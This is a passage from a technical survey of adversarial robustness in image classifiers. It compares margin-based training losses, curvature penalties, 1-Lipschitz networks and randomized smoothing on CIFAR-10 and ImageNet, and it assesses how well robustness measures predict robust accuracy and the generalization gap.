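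The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm. Ding and colleagues combined many PGD attacks, including perturbations made for other networks, while Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack on WRN-28-10, a large network. Plain adversarial training used a budget of 8/255 in both studies.

| Method | Ding: clean | Ding: 8/255 | Ding: 16/255 | Xu: clean | Xu: 8/255 | Xu: 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
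| Adversarial training | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 85.65% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 82.92% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 83.22% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | – | – | – | 85.55% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

At 8/255, MMA was slightly better than adversarial training in its own paper but 9 points worse in the later comparison by Xu and colleagues. TRADES beat adversarial training by more than 6 points in the first study and about 1 point in the second. The difference in attacks cannot explain why adversarial training did better under AutoAttack in the second study than under PGD in the first. Its networks were evidently better trained in the second study. For all the methods, Xu and colleagues averaged the network's weights over the course of training and stopped early to avoid overfitting.

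DyART leads adversarial training by 1.5 points at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DyART reached 18.02% at the same budget, compared with 16.46% for adversarial training and 16.76% for TRADES.

### Penalties on curvature and on departures from linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned their analysis of curvature into a training method called CURE, which penalises curvature of the loss near each training image. Such a penalty can be computed without the full Hessian by comparing the loss gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away, since a large difference over a short distance means high curvature.

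"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" reports that CURE achieves robustness comparable to adversarial training and proposes it as an alternative that needs less computation. It also reports that adversarial perturbations of SVHN house numbers made the images resemble the class the network wrongly predicted.

They call the success of this approach somewhat surprising, because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The second-order bound resolves the apparent conflict, since it implies that linearity is harmful only when the slope is steep relative to the logit margin. Reducing curvature alone does not fix a slope that is too steep for the margin.

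Local linearity regularisation penalises both the slope and the curvature. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines the loss as

ℓ(x) + λ |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| + μ |δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and δ is the perturbation within the budget at which the linear prediction is most wrong. The λ term measures this error, and the μ term measures the change that the gradient predicts. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at the image, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.3, and the actual loss at x + δ is 1.4. The linear prediction is 0.4, so the error is 1.0.

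By the triangle inequality, the loss at any perturbation in the budget is at most the clean loss plus the size of the linear change plus the largest error. If all three are small, no perturbation can raise the loss much. The λ term also penalises a form of gradient masking in which the loss is flat at the image but rises steeply a short distance away. The method must still search for δ at every training step, but the paper reports that this search needs far fewer iterations than the one in adversarial training.

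### Simple and complex margin losses compared

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tried to find out which of the several differences between DyART and the linearised penalty matter. They trained VGG-16, an older and smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and added parts of DyART to the penalty of Elsayed and colleagues. To isolate the effect of the loss, they left out weight averaging and extra training images. They tested the networks at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that follows the cross-entropy gradient. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE.

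| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised margin penalty | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same with λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
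| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The AutoAttack results do not support Brooks and colleagues' conclusion that an initial period of ordinary training and the exponential cost both improve robustness. The simple variant with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, 49.26%, has almost no robust accuracy against the full set of attacks, so APGD-CE failed to find adversarial examples that existed. One likely reason is that the penalty widens the score gap at clean images, which can make the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish.

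Only DyART kept its accuracy under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to its correct gradient for the margin, and the theory supports their explanation because the correct gradient acts at the boundary point. However, their experiment does not fully isolate this cause, because DyART also combines FAB, the soft boundary, the exponential cost and λ = 1000, and no variant has all of these without the correct gradient. The comparison also omits plain adversarial training, so it cannot show whether DyART's loss was worth its complexity on VGG-16.

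DyART did not work reliably either. In the same search over training settings, the DyART model with the highest clean accuracy (84.89%) had 18.77% accuracy under APGD-CE but only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

### The loss, the data and the network

Changing the training data and the network has been associated with larger differences than choosing between good robust losses. Xu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with DyART and reached 54.69% robust accuracy at 8/255 on the original data and 63.89% with additional images from a generative model. Clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69%. The gain in robust accuracy is about six times DyART's lead over adversarial training on the original data, though other settings may also have differed between the two runs.

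DyART's robust accuracy on VGG-16 was 33.24%, 21 points lower than on WRN-28-10 trained without generated images. Network size is only one possible reason, because the VGG-16 experiment also left out weight averaging and used 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation.

The training recipe can also change how much a loss appears to help. Xu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison with a different type of normalisation layer and 100 epochs of training instead of 200. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 53.20% to 46.27% for adversarial training and from 54.69% to 50.03% for DyART, so DyART's lead grew from 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

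## Networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity

The margin-Lipschitz bound guarantees little for an ordinary network, because the upper limits that researchers can compute on the network's Lipschitz constant are far too high. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this problem because none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs, so its scores never change by more than the input does. Its certified L2 radius is the logit margin divided by √2, which takes one forward pass to compute.

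*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a logit margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34, which guarantees that its prediction stays the same within a radius of 0.24.

### Layers that cannot increase distances

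A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if none of those exceeds 1, neither does the network's.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The layer's L2 Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Dividing W by its spectral norm sets the constant to 1, but the layer may still shrink most vectors. If each of twenty layers shrinks the difference between two images by 20%, only about 1% of that difference reaches the scores, and the margins are tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

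An ordinary training step would destroy orthogonality. An early remedy, a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix I, keeps W only approximately orthogonal. Many later methods let training adjust a free matrix V and compute W from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

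This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts from an orthogonal W, multiplies it at each training step by another matrix that is very nearly orthogonal, and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

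An orthogonal kernel does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, so Lai and colleagues apply their formula separately at each frequency of the image's Fourier transform. Hu and colleagues drop convolutions and instead shift some channels by one pixel, which only rearranges the values. Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

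The ReLU activation function never increases distances, but it discards differences between negative values. These networks usually replace it with MaxMin, which groups the values into pairs and sorts each pair. This preserves the lengths of both the vector of values and the gradient.

For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but the weight matrices before and after the ReLU both have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling each down to 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. With MaxMin, the first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. The result is exactly |x|, and both matrices have a spectral norm of 1. ReLU networks can also approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

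### A certificate worked through

Take a network with two input values and two classes. Its first layer uses Lai and colleagues' formula with the single column V = (1, 2), which gives a matrix W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). For the input (1, 0.5):

1. The first layer gives (0.2, −1.1).
2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, so nothing changes.
3. The last layer is an orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). It gives the scores −0.76 and 0.82, so the network predicts the second class.
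4. The logit margin is 1.58, and the certified radius is 1.58/√2, or about 1.117.

The certificate is exact here, because both scores are 0.03 at the input (0.0204, −0.0372), which is 1.117 away. If ReLU replaced MaxMin, step 2 would give (0.2, 0), the logit margin would be 0.04, and the certified radius would be 0.028. That network's boundary would be 0.2 away, so its certificate would cover about a seventh of the true distance.

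The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many programs also estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overestimates the certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues describe an audit of the original code for one well-known kind of certified network. The auditors built a model that the code certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though they could find adversarial examples within that radius.

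### Why the limit does not restrict the boundary

Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any predictions. In principle, then, the limit does not reduce accuracy, though the rescaled network's certificates may be tiny. For two classes, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger result in *Pay attention to your loss*: any boundary, however complicated, is the decision boundary of some 1-Lipschitz function whose certificates are as large as possible.

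The function is the signed distance to the boundary. Let d(x) be the L2 distance from x to the nearest boundary point, and let f(x) be d(x) on one side and −d(x) on the other. Two cases show that f is 1-Lipschitz:

- If x and z are on the same side, f changes by the difference between d(x) and d(z). By the triangle inequality, this is at most ‖x − z‖.
- If they are on opposite sides, f changes by d(x) + d(z). The straight line from x to z crosses the boundary at some point b, so d(x) is at most ‖x − b‖ and d(z) is at most ‖b − z‖. These two lengths add up to ‖x − z‖.

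The function f can be turned into two class scores, f/√2 and −f/√2. The score vector changes by exactly as much as f does, so it is also 1-Lipschitz. The logit margin is √2 times d(x), so dividing it by √2 gives the true distance to the boundary. The gradient of f lies along the line through x and the nearest boundary point, so an attacker can find the smallest perturbation in one step. This does not make the classifier less robust, because the perturbation must still have length d(x) to reach the boundary.

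A real network must also be able to approximate this function. Earlier work proved that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof limits the weights in a different norm from the L2 norm used in these certificates. Brau, Piras and colleagues caution that the proof does not transfer directly to the L2 norm, and they know of no such result for networks with several outputs. In encouraging experiments, however, Béthune and colleagues fitted a nearly fractal boundary and trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

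### How the loss trades accuracy for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, as an ordinary network can, so every image continues to influence training, even one with a large margin. Béthune and colleagues control this influence by multiplying the scores by a number τ before computing the loss.

With two classes and a score gap g, the benefit of widening the gap slightly is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(τg)). An image with a gap of 0.2 has 90% as much influence as an image on the boundary when τ = 1, but only 4% as much when τ = 20. A small τ makes training widen margins that are already large, even if that causes errors elsewhere. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, counting the margins of misclassified images as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be barely better than chance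 even when the classes do not overlap. A large τ gives priority to correcting errors, which raises accuracy but leaves smaller certificates. With well-chosen settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Another method subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the loss. With an offset of √2ε, an image certified at exactly ε has the same loss as an image on the boundary would have without the offset, so training continues to widen its margin. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the 1-Lipschitz function that minimizes a related loss approximates the signed distance to the boundary. This loss rewards larger margins and adds a penalty for those below a threshold.

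Lai and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks are too inflexible to give every image a large margin. Their logit annealing loss reduces the weight of images that already have one, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose label is proven not to change within a given radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

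### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

Even if a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists, it may be hard to learn from limited data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a case where an accurate classifier is trivial to learn, but learning a robust one requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values.

In the paper's example, each input has d values. The first d − 1 are randomly +1 or −1, and they determine the label through a fixed but arbitrary rule. The last value is tiny, either +δ or −δ, and its sign indicates the label. A classifier that uses only the last value is always right on clean data, but an attacker allowed a perturbation of size δ can set that value to zero. A robust classifier has to use the rule, and the label for one combination of signs gives no information about the labels for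 the others.

When d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over all possible rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule.

CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remaining components reached about 85% test accuracy. These faint features are useful for ordinary classification, but a small perturbation can overwrite them. When Prach and Lampert removed only the components between the 16 strongest and the faint ones, ordinary training still reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only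 35% robust accuracy.

They also varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images. Each doubling raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points, while longer training on the same images helped much less. Their networks had enough capacity for the existing data, since one of them fitted the training images almost perfectly even at a certified radius of 1, though it did much worse on test images. A single architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss.

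Smoothness can also require more parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke consider n training examples with d input values each and some noise in the labels. They show that, for a broad class of data distributions, any model with p parameters whose training error is below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, while roughly n are enough if the fit need not be smooth. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This figure is only a rough guide, because the pixels of a photograph are far from independent and the constants are unknown.

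The law gives a necessary number of parameters for fitting the training data, so exceeding it does not guarantee good results on new images. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters on the original CIFAR-10 data, certified accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.2% at 36/255 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. They report that certified accuracy declined as they enlarged the network further, and they attribute this to overfitting to a small dataset. This is hard to reconcile with Béthune and colleagues' advice that a 1-Lipschitz network can be arbitrarily large without overfitting if the margin is suitable. The bound behind that advice does not depend on the size of the network, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values.

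Increasing model size helped more on ImageNet, which has far more images. In tests on 400 of its classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a Lipschitz limit without changing its layers. It makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value in each copy, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label.

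Averaging over the noise prevents the probability of a label from changing abruptly as the image moves. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives a given label, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Whatever the original classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Using these values as scores in the earlier bound m/2L gives a certified radius of

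(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two scores are 1.28 and −1.28, so m is 2.56. L is 2, and the radius is 2.56/4, or about 0.64.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on sampling and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, this shows that p_A is at least 0.993, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius cannot exceed 1.23. A larger radius requires more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. The certificate for a 1-Lipschitz network takes one forward pass and does not depend on random sampling.

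### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table shows results for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network, and AOL is an older design that rescales its weight matrices. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
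| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, though its clean accuracy is more than 13 points below LipNeXt's. Adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, more than the difference between BRONet and LipNeXt in either setting.

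On ImageNet, LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points over earlier work at this radius, but that comparison covers only networks trained without generated images. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and 2 million generated images, had already reached 40.7%. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate network for a radius of 1, the usual choice in work on randomized smoothing. It reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier 1-Lipschitz network.

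The true robust accuracy of these networks may be considerably higher than their certified accuracy. For a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 72/255 was 55.3%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.7%. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%.

### L2 certificates at L-infinity budgets

These radii are small by the standards of L-infinity attacks. For CIFAR-10, dividing an L2 radius by √3,072, about 55, gives the L-infinity radius it guarantees. An L2 radius of 36/255 therefore covers changes of up to 0.65/255 in every value, less than one step of the colour scale, and a radius of 108/255 covers changes of up to 1.95/255.

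A network would need a certified L2 radius of 1.74, and so a logit margin of about 2.46, to cover the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, no image had a logit margin above 2.0, even when the loss put extra weight on large margins.

The conversion also requires much more protection than an L-infinity attack calls for. An L2 budget of 1.74 lets an attacker change three input values from darkest to brightest, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps. A network might therefore withstand the L-infinity attack without having an L2 certificate close to 1.74.

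But the conversion explains only part of BRONet's weakness at 8/255. Under an L-infinity AutoAttack, the larger BRONet trained without generated images had 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. Networks designed for L-infinity certificates do better at the larger budget. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values each unit can take when every input value may vary within the budget. A network trained with it had a certified accuracy of 35.3% at 8/255, higher than BRONet's accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was 48.9%.

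## How well the measures predict robustness across trained models

A 1-Lipschitz network has a known limit on its slope, but for most networks researchers can only estimate slopes and margins. How useful these estimates are depends on what researchers want to predict. They may want to predict robust accuracy on test images, which helps in choosing between networks. They may also want to predict the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, or which individual images an attacker can make a given network misclassify.

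A measure may predict a network's robust accuracy on test images, the gap between its training and test robust accuracy, or which images fail under attack, without predicting the other two. Suppose network A has 60% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images, while network B has 95% and 55%. B is the better choice, although its gap is 40 points and A's is 10. An ordinary network with 0% on both has no gap. You can't tell from these figures which images fail. The logit margins that Ngnawé and colleagues studied can rank images by vulnerability within most robust networks, but ROBY and RDI give only one number per network. Large comparisons also tend to average each measure over many images, so they are evidence only about robust accuracy and the gap.

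### Local slopes and robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues compared six training methods by how fast the resulting networks' scores could change near test images. For each image, they used gradient ascent to search within the perturbation budget for the largest total change in all the scores per unit of L-infinity distance. They averaged the results over the test images to get the network's empirical Lipschitz constant.

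The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation radius of 0.031. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes at the training images. Robust self-training (RST) adds a robust loss, weighted by λ, to the ordinary one. RST can also use unlabelled images, but this version did not.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Robust generalization gap |
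|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 3.94 |
| Local linearity regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 | 4.50 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 20.67 | 36.26 |
| RST, λ = 1 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 23.15 | 41.31 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 23.80 | 43.54 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 49.94 |
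| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 42.65 |

The steepest network has no robust accuracy and the smoothest has the most. But the networks trained with gradient regularisation and adversarial training have similar constants (28.5 and 26.2) and very different robust accuracies (21.3% and 43.5%). Lower clean accuracy accounts for less than 3 percentage points of this difference.

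The rest probably comes from the logit margins. This constant adds up the changes in all the scores, so it directly limits how fast the gap between any two of them can close, and the guaranteed radius is m/L rather than m/2L. At an image with the network's average constant, an attack at 0.031 could close a gap of at most 0.81 after adversarial training and 0.88 after gradient regularisation. If every image had its network's average constant and the bound were exact, 43.5% of the test images would have a logit margin above 0.81 in the adversarially trained network, and 21.3% would have one above 0.88 in the gradient-regularised network.

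Yang and colleagues do not report the margins, so this is an inference, but it fits how the two methods work. A network can reduce a penalty on slopes by shrinking all its scores, which also shrinks the margins. Adversarial training instead requires the true class to have the highest score on the perturbed image.

In a second exception, on MNIST, the smaller of two networks was smoother when trained with TRADES at β = 6 than with adversarial training (a constant of 2.87 against 8.84) but less robust (93.68% against 97.21%). About half of this gap in robust accuracy was due to lower clean accuracy, which was 97.54% against 99.31%. The attack overturned 3.9% of all predictions in the TRADES network and 2.1% in the adversarially trained one, so the margins of the vulnerable images had probably shrunk even more than the slopes. The TRADES network classified only 97.50% of its clean training images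 correctly, which suggests the penalty was too strong for a network of this size. On the larger network, the same setting gave both the lowest constant, 1.36, and the highest robust accuracy, 98.73%.

Lowering the slope can also stop improving robustness. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 reduced the constant from 397 to 201, but robust accuracy stayed at about 82% and clean accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92%.

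### What happened when dropout changed the slope

Yang and colleagues then repeated some training runs with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. This gives closer comparisons because the training method and data stay the same. They used dropout with adversarial training, RST with λ = 2, and TRADES with β = 3 and 6, on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

In all eight cases, the local Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the constant fell from 13.05 to 8.13 and robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. For RST on the same dataset, the constant rose from 23.80 to 34.45 and robust accuracy fell from 41.75% to 40.24%. These results are better evidence that the constant predicts robustness than the comparison between methods is, though dropout may also have changed the margins.

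The generalization gap shrank in all eight cases, even where robust accuracy on test images fell. For RST on CIFAR-10, dropout reduced robust accuracy much more on training images than on test images. This narrowed the gap from 43.54 to 33.07 points, so choosing the network with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the less robust one.

### Correlations created by mixing ordinary and robust networks

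Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once. Any property that it changes will correlate with robust accuracy in a collection that includes both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Consider eight invented networks:

| Training | Slope | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 1% |
| Ordinary | 90 | 3% |
| Ordinary | 100 | 0% |
| Ordinary | 110 | 2% |
| Adversarial | 10 | 47% |
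| Adversarial | 12 | 49% |
| Adversarial | 14 | 46% |
| Adversarial | 16 | 48% |

Across all eight networks, a linear fit on slope explains 96% of the variation in robust accuracy, and Kendall's τ is −0.57. Within each group of four, with or without adversarial training, the correlation between slope and robust accuracy is exactly zero. Slope therefore shows which networks had adversarial training, which is useful when their history is unknown, but it doesn't help in choosing among the four robust ones.

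Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 results above, Kendall's τ between the Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is −0.47 across all ten networks but 0.05 without the three least robust. The direction of the relation also changes between methods. Raising β in TRADES made the network smoother, while raising λ in RST made it slightly steeper, yet both increased robustness. Seven networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that a correlation across all networks need not hold among the robust ones.

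### A comparison of 1,344 networks

In 2023, Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested 17 measures on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied eight settings:

- the architecture (one ResNet and two wider ones)
- the training method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES, or MART, a related method that also acts on probability margins)
- the number of attack steps during training (1 or 10)
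- the optimizer (ordinary gradient descent or adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training)
- the batch size
- data augmentation
- extra training data
- early stopping

They computed every measure on the training images and also computed eight of them on attacked versions of those images. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images.

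The table gives Kendall's τ for some of the measures. A positive τ means networks with a higher value of the measure tend to have a larger gap or a higher robust accuracy. The middle column covers only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images was at most 1.5, which leaves out those that had not learned to resist the attack.

| Measure | Gap, all networks | Gap, robust networks | Test robust accuracy, all networks |
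|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Probability margin, clean images | 0.24 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| KL divergence, clean to attacked | −0.45 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Length of input gradient, clean images | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.17 |
| Rise in clean loss, worst weight change | −0.07 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
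| Rise in attacked loss, random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.42 |

The probability margin is the true class's probability minus the highest probability among the other classes, averaged over the images. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the probability margin but not the input margin, so these results do not directly test the distance to the boundary.

Kim and colleagues also compared networks within small groups whose members differed in only one setting. Each measure's correlations varied widely between groups, partly because a setting with two options gives groups of only two networks, for which τ is either 1 or −1. When only the number of attack steps differed, the average τ between the attacked-image margin and the gap was 0.84, so the network with the larger margin had the larger gap in about 92% of pairs.

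An average over such pairs can hide the effect of the settings that stay fixed within each pair, so the study's main analysis groups all the networks that share one setting. The correlation between attacked-image margin and gap was 0.79 across all networks, but it averaged 0.59 among networks trained with the same method and 0.48 among those trained with the same number of attack steps. Some of the overall correlation therefore comes from differences between the groups.

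### Why a larger margin can accompany a larger gap

Larger margins can go with worse generalization because Kim and colleagues measured the margins on the training images. The generalization gap is the robust accuracy on those images minus the robust accuracy on test images. Learning the training images more thoroughly raises both their margins and their robust accuracy. If robust accuracy rises less on the test images, the gap grows.

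The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues had 93.45% robust accuracy on training images and 43.51% on test images. If training had stopped when robust accuracy was 60% on training images and 43.51% on test images, the network would have had smaller margins on the training images and a gap between training and test accuracy of about 16 points instead of 50, but the same robustness on new images.

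The attacked-image margin also has a τ of 0.60 with robust accuracy on test images, so models with larger margins tend to have both a larger gap and better robustness. Kim and colleagues conclude that maximizing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalization. The correlation with the gap does not itself show harm. Their best support is that test robustness was highest where cross-entropy on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, rather than where it was lowest.

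In the paper's table, the attacked-image margin correlates positively with the gap (0.79), although the summary of findings at the start of the paper describes the correlation between margin and the gap as negative. The corresponding negative value, −0.78, is for cross-entropy, which falls as the margin grows.

The gap between training and test robust accuracy is also much easier to predict than test robust accuracy itself. Among the robust networks, a linear formula combining cross-entropy on attacked training images with one other measure explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, while similar regressions for test robust accuracy explained 4% to 48%. The high figures are less impressive than they look because cross-entropy on attacked training images largely determines training robust accuracy, one of the two quantities that define the gap. Anyone who can compute the cross-entropy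 can also measure training robust accuracy directly.

### Measures whose correlations changed

The local Lipschitz constant had a τ of −0.23 with the gap across all networks, so steeper networks seemed to generalize better. This is probably because ordinary networks are steep and have almost no robust accuracy on training or test images, so their gap is near zero. Among the robust networks, τ was 0.04.

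The constant predicted robust accuracy on test images better, with a τ of −0.40 overall and −0.45 on average within training methods. This agrees with the dropout results, but some networks trained by the same method can be robust while others are not. The study included many networks trained against a single-step attack, which sometimes leaves a network with no resistance to PGD.

Boundary thickness, by contrast, had almost no correlation with the gap across all networks, but among the robust ones thicker boundaries went with smaller gaps. The correlation was also strong among networks that had plain adversarial training, the only kind of training in the original study of thickness. That study's finding therefore holds in a larger sample, but not across training methods in general.

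One margin measure's correlation with the gap changed sign because of how the measure is defined. The measure is 1/γ², where γ is the probability margin that 10% of the training images fall below. A higher value should mean a smaller margin, but squaring removes the sign of γ, so a network with γ = −0.5, which misclassifies more than 10% of the images, gets the same value of 4 as one with γ = 0.5. On clean images, τ was 0.07 for all networks and −0.48 for the robust ones, among which negative values of γ are probably rarer.

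The length of the input gradient, meaning the steepness of the loss at a training image, was more consistent. Longer gradients went with smaller gaps in both groups. This correlation partly reflects how well a network fits its training images, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. But when Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar cross-entropy on attacked images, the correlation was still −0.35, the strongest of all the measures in that test.

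To check their results, Kim and colleagues applied the measures to more than 100 published networks from RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The probability margins, the cross-entropies and the length of the input gradient again correlated with the gap on all three datasets.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on PGD. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their networks would take at least a year on six graphics cards. For 30 RobustBench networks, the gaps under PGD and AutoAttack were almost proportional, with two exceptions, one of which was a network trained with MMA.

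### Flatness and the weight-curvature index

The last two rows of the table measure flatness, or how little the loss rises when the network's weights change. This is different from having a gently bending decision boundary or scores that change slowly with the input. The correlations in these rows are weak or in the opposite direction from what many researchers would expect, given their view that flat solutions generalize better.

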